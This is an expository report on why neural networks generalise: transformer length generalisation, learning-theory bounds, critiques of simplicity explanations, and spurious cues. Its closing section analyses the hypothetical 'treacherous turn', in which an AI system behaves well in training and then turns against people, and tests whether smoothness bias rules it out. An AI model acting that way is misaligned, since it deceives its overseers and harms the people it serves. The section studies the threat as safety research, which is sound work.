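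A fully connected network can draw the 7 with little more than one nonzero weight per lit pixel, but it needs at least 784 in every layer to copy all images. A convolutional network can copy them with one shared nonzero weight per layer. Counting nonzero weights therefore explains why the two designs differ, which program length cannot do. But it does not explain why the 20-layer convolutional network didn't learn to copy, since 20 nonzero weights would have been enough.

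*Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions* suggests another measure based on layers, the number of ways to split a function into a sequence of simpler functions. It argues that functions with more splits have a larger volume. This number doesn't distinguish the identity from other reversible functions. The identity splits into any reversible function followed by its inverse, but every other reversible function splits in just as many ways.

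### Copying strings with a transformer

A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it can compute the identity function with a single rule for strings of any length. Whether it learns that rule depends on whether the strings contain repeated symbols. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, trained transformers to copy strings of up to 40 symbols in which no symbol appeared twice. These transformers copied strings of 50 symbols perfectly. When the strings were made from only two different symbols, so that symbols had to repeat, transformers failed on strings longer than those in training.

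When every symbol is different, the transformer can copy by finding the symbol it has just written in the original and writing the one that follows. Attention heads that do this are called induction heads. To copy "a c d b", the network writes "a", finds "a" in the original and continues with "c". For "a b a a b", this rule fails after the first "a", because "a" is sometimes followed by "b" and sometimes by "a". The network then has to keep track of its position, which is harder to do in the same way at every length.

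Zhou and colleagues made this idea of difficulty precise by measuring program length in a restricted version of RASP, a programming language designed to match the operations of a transformer. RASP has no loops or branches. The restricted version, RASP-L, allows only small whole numbers, and the only arithmetic a program can do on positions is to compare them or move by one. They conjectured that a transformer trained on a task is likely to solve it on longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program fits the training data.

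The conjecture fitted the seven tasks in their main experiments. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most common symbol and copying distinct symbols, all of which have short RASP-L programs. They failed to do so on addition, parity and copying with repeated symbols, for which the researchers had found no simple program. On parity, the transformers did no better than chance when strings were at least five symbols longer than those in training.

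Part of this agreement is by design, because Zhou and colleagues chose the restrictions to exclude operations they expected to be hard to learn. Changing the tasks is a better test. The parity task had a short program when the transformer wrote down the running parity, with labels to help it find its place, and all the networks trained this way on strings of length up to 40 solved strings of length 50. Writing out intermediate steps made performance worse when those steps needed a longer program than the original task, as with one way of finding the most common symbol.

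In another experiment, similar to Marcus's, a transformer was trained to detect whether 20 bits were all 1, but the last five bits were always 1 in training. It still gave the right answer on every test string in which one of those five bits was 0. RASP-L program length predicts this, because a one-line program can search for a 0. The measure of Abbe and colleagues, which favours polynomials with little weight on long terms, predicts that the network will ignore the last five bits. So does DNF size, because a formula for 15 bits is shorter than one for 20. Average sensitivity predicts the correct result, because the "and" of all 20 bits changes its answer at fewer places than any other function that fits the training data. According to Zhou and colleagues, the result does not hold for ordinary fully connected networks.

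*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short RASP program makes a task easy to learn. It suggests that a large transformer with random weights would mix many computations together, and that training would make progress only after finding one that improves the model's answers.

Later work replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a formal language whose rules count how often something has occurred so far and compare the counts. For example, a rule can state that a string contains more a's than b's. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that if a task can be expressed in C-RASP, transformers are guaranteed to generalise to longer inputs than they were trained on, but only under an idealised model of training. The model assumes that transformers trained on longer and longer inputs settle on the same algorithm.

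The evidence that transformers fail on tasks outside C-RASP comes from experiments. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) gives two tasks, parity and remembering the most recent symbol of a certain kind, that are provably outside even a version of C-RASP with some access to positions. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports experiments on many simple languages, with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages in C-RASP and fell with length for the others.

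Large language models have seen far more text than these small networks, including a great deal of copying. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The models copied strings of up to 50 symbols almost perfectly, with or without repeated symbols. The researchers then asked them to copy meaningless text of about 500 tokens. In outputs of roughly the right length, almost every error began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places, where an induction head has no unique answer.

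Pretraining also introduced differences that the theory does not predict. Copying backwards should be no harder than copying forwards, but the models were worse at it. They had stronger attention heads for finding the next symbol than for finding the previous one. This difference largely disappeared when Veitsman and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on separate copying and lookup tasks with inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 101 to 200 symbols, the trained model stayed perfect on every task that the theory predicted would extend to longer inputs and lost accuracy on all the others.

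Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, so these error patterns may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. Veitsman and colleagues also point out that a model trained on very long texts may seldom be given an input longer than any it was trained on. The theory concerns those longer inputs, and a model can copy a long string correctly without having learned a rule that works at every length.

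A task that C-RASP can express may still be hard to learn. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss parity on strings with at most k a's, which C-RASP can express for any fixed k. A transformer should therefore generalize to longer strings on this task, but in experiments transformers fail even for k = 50. The paper also notes that no general procedure can calculate how long the training strings must be for a C-RASP task.

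Their answer is to take the length of the rule into account. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they proved that the number of training strings needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest rule. The size of a rule for parity with at most k a's grows as a power of k, so the bound on the number of strings is exponential in k. A rule that only checks for more than k a's must contain the number k, which takes about log k digits, so the bound grows only as a power of k. In the experiments of Zetzsche and colleagues, transformers generalized much better on this task than on parity. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not prove that parity needs exponentially many examples.

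## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalisation

If researchers agreed on a measure of simplicity and showed that networks always learn the simplest function that fits the data, they would know what networks learn, but not why such functions are so often right about new inputs. The philosophers Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that current explanations of generalisation leave this unexplained.

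### A theorem about classes of functions

Classical learning theory does link simplicity to good prediction, but the simplicity belongs to a class, the whole set of functions that a learner could return. The easiest case is a class of M functions, with m training examples that come from the same source as the new inputs. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gets all m examples right with probability at most e^(−εm). The chance that any function this bad passes is therefore at most M·e^(−εm). This chance is no more than δ if

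ε = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 1,000 functions, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.0002. So with 95 per cent confidence, any function in the class that fits all the examples is wrong on at most one new input in 5,000.

The proof doesn't depend on what the functions look like, so a thousand tables of random outputs get the same guarantee as a thousand straight lines. The general theorem replaces M with the capacity of the class, which measures how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary labels. The class of waves sin αx has only one adjustable number, α, but Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that it has infinite capacity and so gets no guarantee.

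The theorem also holds whether or not the world is simple. If a small class of functions is wrong for the task, the problem will usually show up as high training error.

The guarantee is useless for large networks. A network with a million weights that can each take two values can compute up to 2^1,000,000 functions, and the formula then limits the error only to 1,386 per cent. In a 2017 experiment, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave training images random labels, and ordinary networks fitted them almost perfectly. This counts against the idea that training reaches only a small part of this class in practice.

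If noise makes 10 per cent of labels unpredictable, a network that fits every training label has no training error but is wrong on at least 10 per cent of new examples. No theorem can then show that the two error rates will be close, however much data there is.

### From classes to single functions

Many functions can fit the data perfectly. According to newer explanations, a network predicts well because training picks one with a small norm, a smooth shape or a short description. Mikhail Belkin, who helped to develop this view, calls the preference for smooth fits "a very pure form of Occam's razor", the maxim that simpler explanations are better.

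Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no comparable theorem for single functions. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

A preference for smoothness helps a learner generalise only if the labellings that occur in practice tend to be smooth. The two-by-two-pixel images from the start of the report show why. If a learner trains on 12 of the 16 images, there are 16 ways to label the other four. Every learner gets an average of two of the four right across these 16 labellings, so a preference for smoothness loses as much accuracy on some labellings as it gains on others.

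### Bounds for single functions

A possible reply is that theorems about single functions do exist. The calculation above gave each function an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ. One can instead give each function f its own share P(f), as long as the shares add up to at most 1 and are fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, any function that fits all the examples then has an error of at most

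(ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If a function with a K-bit description gets the share 2^(−K), functions with short descriptions have strong guarantees. The table again uses 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Length of description | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1.4% |
| 10,000 bits | 13.9% |
| 166,096 bits | No limit |

The last row is the length needed to list random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes. This bound can therefore distinguish real labels from random ones, which a bound for the whole class of functions cannot do. PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to weighted collections of them. The limit of 13.4 per cent that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated for handwritten digits is a PAC-Bayes bound.

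Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound depends on the choice of shares. One could give large shares to very irregular functions, and the theorem would give those functions an equally strong guarantee. The guarantee is strong only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, and whether they do depends on the data.

This answer is right about what remains unexplained, but it understates what the bounds prove. Once someone has fixed a code and found a short function that fits the data, the guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple. The bounds don't explain why a short function can fit the labels of photographs.

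Skalse's own explanation depends on the same fact about the world. Singular learning theory counts, roughly, how many ways the weights can change without changing the function. In this theory, a Bayesian learner with enough data provably favours regions of weight space with many such changes. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse objected that functions in these regions need not be simple, because their simplicity depends on how the network's design turns weights into functions. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, agreed that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on "natural" data, or what "natural" means.

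A commenter then asked Skalse why short programs should lead to low test error. He replied that real problems tend to have short programs, which he called "an assumption about the real world" that mathematics cannot establish. Elsewhere in the discussion, he wrote that networks must typically learn functions of low Kolmogorov complexity, since otherwise they would not generalise well. Here he inferred simplicity from the fact that networks generalise, so this argument can't also explain why they do.

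Skalse thought a full explanation must show whether networks' inductive bias matches what people expect of the world. He believed computational complexity captures most of these expectations, and concluded that "we must somewhere, in some way, connect neural networks to computational complexity". Jacot's theorem on circuits and Musat's on looped transformers begin to make this connection, but neither shows that training finds the simple functions in question.

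### Whether the data are simple

The broadest way to close the gap is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. They add that the success of machine learning might be evidence that the world is simple, but this would use the success to support the assumption, when they are looking for an explanation of the success.

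Another possibility is that people make data simple when they choose categories and collect and standardise examples. This explanation fits curated image collections better than internet text, which nobody organised this way.

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) make the narrower claim that a preference for functions with small norms works for images because images are themselves smooth. Brightness usually changes little within an object and sharply at its edges, and this pattern looks similar at every scale. In photographs of woodland in a New Jersey park, the power of the variation at spatial frequency k fell roughly as 1/k², so detail ten times as fine had about a hundredth of the power.

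This argument conflates two kinds of smoothness. Brightness within a photograph is a function of two inputs, the horizontal and vertical position, whereas a classifier is a function of the whole photograph, which has thousands of pixels. Suppose someone labelled photographs by whether the brightness of the top left pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, was an odd number. The photographs would be as smooth as before, but changing that pixel's brightness by 1 would change the label. Similarly, the experiment with random labels left the images unchanged but made good prediction impossible.

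Smooth images may help indirectly, because they vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Batterman and Woodward also observe that few pictures are halfway between a cat and a dog. This is more directly relevant, because it means a classifier can be nearly constant around each class and still fit the data.

### Two networks with the same training

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove that a network's behaviour on the training examples does not determine its predictions elsewhere. They construct two networks that have the same outputs, errors and gradients on the training set at every step, but give different answers to a new input. A theory of training that describes only behaviour on the training set would therefore still need an assumption to predict answers to new inputs.

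The identity function provides a small example. Let the first network compute wx, with one weight w that starts at 0, and train it on the points (1, 1) and (2, 2). Training raises w to 1. Let the second network compute

wx + 10w·ψ(x),

where ψ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at x = 1.5 and 0 at both training inputs. The extra term and its gradient are zero at those inputs, so training again raises w to 1. For the input 1.5, the first network returns 1.5 and the second returns 11.5.

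Litman and Guo conclude that predicting test outputs from training data requires a smoothness assumption. But both of their networks have derivatives of every order, so the assumption must limit how large the derivatives are. The assumption also doesn't have to be about smoothness, since requiring the network to be linear would exclude the bump too. Their example shows that some assumption about how the network behaves between training inputs is necessary, but not which one real networks satisfy.

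They also derive what a smoothness assumption can provide. If the data lie on a surface of d dimensions and the network has m bounded derivatives, the part of the test outputs that the training outputs leave undetermined shrinks with n examples at a rate of about

n^(−(m/d − 1/2)).

Ten times as much data makes the bound ten times smaller when d = 2 and m = 3, but only 11 per cent smaller when d = 20 and m = 11. This is the curse of dimensionality again, and Litman and Guo say the bound is most informative when the data have few dimensions.

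### Letting the data choose the activation function

If a preference for simple functions works because it matches the data, a different preference should work better on some data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 20 data sets by choosing the network's activation function separately for each task.

They defined the activation function by about 50 points between −5 and 5, joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a new network with the current function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on held-out examples. To measure the complexity of a trained network, they followed its output along a straight line between two training examples and added up its rises and falls. Like effective degree, this measures roughness between real examples, but it counts the full rise or fall of a steady slope.

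On four standard image datasets, including handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions improved classification only slightly or not at all. When the search started from a ReLU, it ended with a slightly rounded version much like the widely used GELU. Starting from a function that was zero everywhere, it found wavelike functions that did about as well, so ReLUs suit these tasks but aren't necessary for them.

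The researchers then trained networks to predict the class number of the same images as a quantity, and rounded the answer to the nearest class. Learned functions now gave clear improvements, and more complex networks were more accurate. This is probably because of how the answer was encoded. As the input changes from a picture of a 1 to a picture of a 9, a smooth output passes through 5, even if none of the images in between looks like a 5. The images were the same in both tasks, so their statistics alone cannot explain why one task suited ReLUs better.

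Teney and colleagues also tested networks on 16 tabular data sets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, which split the data at sharp thresholds. Networks with learned activation functions matched the trees, and those with a separate learned function for each input column sometimes did better. The best level of complexity varied between data sets, and on some it was low.

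The largest differences were on arithmetic tasks of the kind used to study grokking. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned function reached high accuracy on new cases about ten times as fast as ReLU networks. The functions learned for modular addition resembled sine waves, which suits the trigonometric solution. The researchers also learned one function for 22 tasks and scored each task by accuracy or speed relative to the best result. Across all 22 tasks, the shared function averaged 61.5 per cent, functions learned for single tasks averaged 54.0 per cent, and ReLU averaged 19.9 per cent.

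An activation function tuned to a task should beat one that isn't, so some improvement is unsurprising. But the same tuning helped little on image classification, which suggests that ReLUs already suited image classification and not the other tasks. The results support the claim that a preference has to fit the data. They don't show that complexity is all that matters, because networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy when predicting class numbers on one of the image sets.

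### When the simplest cue is the wrong one

Even on images, a preference for simplicity can lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. In the tests of the effective degree penalty, networks given a digit joined to a photograph relied almost entirely on the digit. Teney and colleagues found the same with ten classes. When only the photograph was informative, a ReLU network got 10 per cent right, no better than guessing.

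An activation function tuned for the photographs made the network use them much more. However, the researchers had tuned it on held-out pictures in which only the photograph predicted the class, so they had supplied the information about which half to use. With enough training, the network still came to rely mainly on the digits.

The amount of data also affects which cue a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule that takes L bits to describe, and leaves an average of D bits per example to correct its predictions, has a total cost for N examples of

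L + N·D.

A simple but inaccurate rule needs the fewest bits in total when there are few examples, because L matters most. As N grows, accuracy matters more. The table shows the total number of bits for three rules with invented values of L and D.

| Rule | L | D | 1,000 examples | 50,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple misleading cue | 100 | 0.5 | **600** | 25,100 | 500,100 |
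| Reliable cue | 2,100 | 0.1 | 2,200 | **7,100** | 102,100 |
| Complex misleading cue | 22,100 | 0 | 22,100 | 22,100 | **22,100** |

The learner switches to the reliable cue at 5,000 examples and stops using it at 200,000. More data can therefore make a network less reliable when conditions change, even as its predictions improve on examples like those in training.

Marty and colleagues tested this with networks that had to sort handwritten digits into small and large numbers. The colour of the digit was a simple misleading cue. A pattern in the last column of pixels was a complex one, because the network had to memorise many patterns to use it. The formula predicted how many examples networks would need before they switched from one cue to another, and the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, while the formula predicts a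 sudden change.

The researchers estimated L for a cue by training networks on data in which only that cue was informative, and summing their excess prediction loss as they learned it. A cue is therefore "simple" here if networks learn it from few examples. The theory correctly predicts which of two cues a network will use from how readily it learns each one alone, but it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape.

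### Sudden changes of behaviour outside training

In a treacherous turn, an AI system behaves well during training and turns against people later. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope have argued that neural networks are unlikely to learn this behaviour by default, because they favour smooth, low-frequency functions. On their account, a treacherous turn is high-frequency because the system's behaviour changes abruptly between the training inputs and later ones.

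Belrose and Pope also wrote *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which criticises a common reason for expecting AI systems to scheme: schemers could have many different goals, so there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. Generalisation shows why such a count is weak evidence of what training will produce. Bad ways to label test images vastly outnumber good ones, yet networks usually find good ones. The high-frequency argument adds a claim about what training favours.

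This argument has sounder logic than the claim that networks should learn the identity function because it is smooth. A learner with a perfect smoothness bias may fail to learn a smooth target, but it will never learn a rough function when a smoother one fits the training data. So the argument works if good behaviour throughout is smoother than good behaviour followed by a turn to bad behaviour. That comparison depends on the measure of smoothness and on how far apart the inputs are.

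Suppose a single number x describes the situation, training covers x from 0 to 1, and an output of 1 means cooperation while −1 means its opposite. If the output changes from 1 to −1 at a steady rate over a distance g, the squared slope adds up to 4/g. That is 40 for a distance of 0.1, but only 0.4 for a distance of 10. A turn is therefore a high-frequency change only if it happens close to the training inputs. A learner that minimises gradient energy would still choose constant cooperation, which has no slope, but the penalty for the alternative becomes very small as the distance grows.

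A learner that minimises curvature might not learn to cooperate. If the output falls from 1 to 0.95 within the training range, the straightest continuation reaches 0 at x = 20 and −1 at x = 40. The preference for smoothness then produces the change in behaviour, without an abrupt step.

The argument is strongest in cases like Marcus's even-number example, where one input bit is 0 throughout training and 1 once the system is in use. The least sensitive function that fits the training data ignores this bit, so flipping it does not change the network's behaviour. But if the network should behave differently in use than in training, the same bias will prevent it from learning to do so.

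A real system receives no such bit and has to infer its situation from complicated inputs. Rahaman and colleagues found with their flower-shaped curves that a function can change rapidly along the data and still be smooth in the surrounding space. Frequency is a low-level property, and nobody has shown how to calculate it for something as abstract as deception, so the claim that a treacherous turn has a high frequency is an intuition.

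The argument also applies only to changes in behaviour that a network doesn't need to fit the training data. If training includes situations that resemble real use and rewards different behaviour in them, the network has to learn the difference to fit the data. Image classifiers do this routinely. For example, the accurate networks studied by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues changed their answers quickly between classes.
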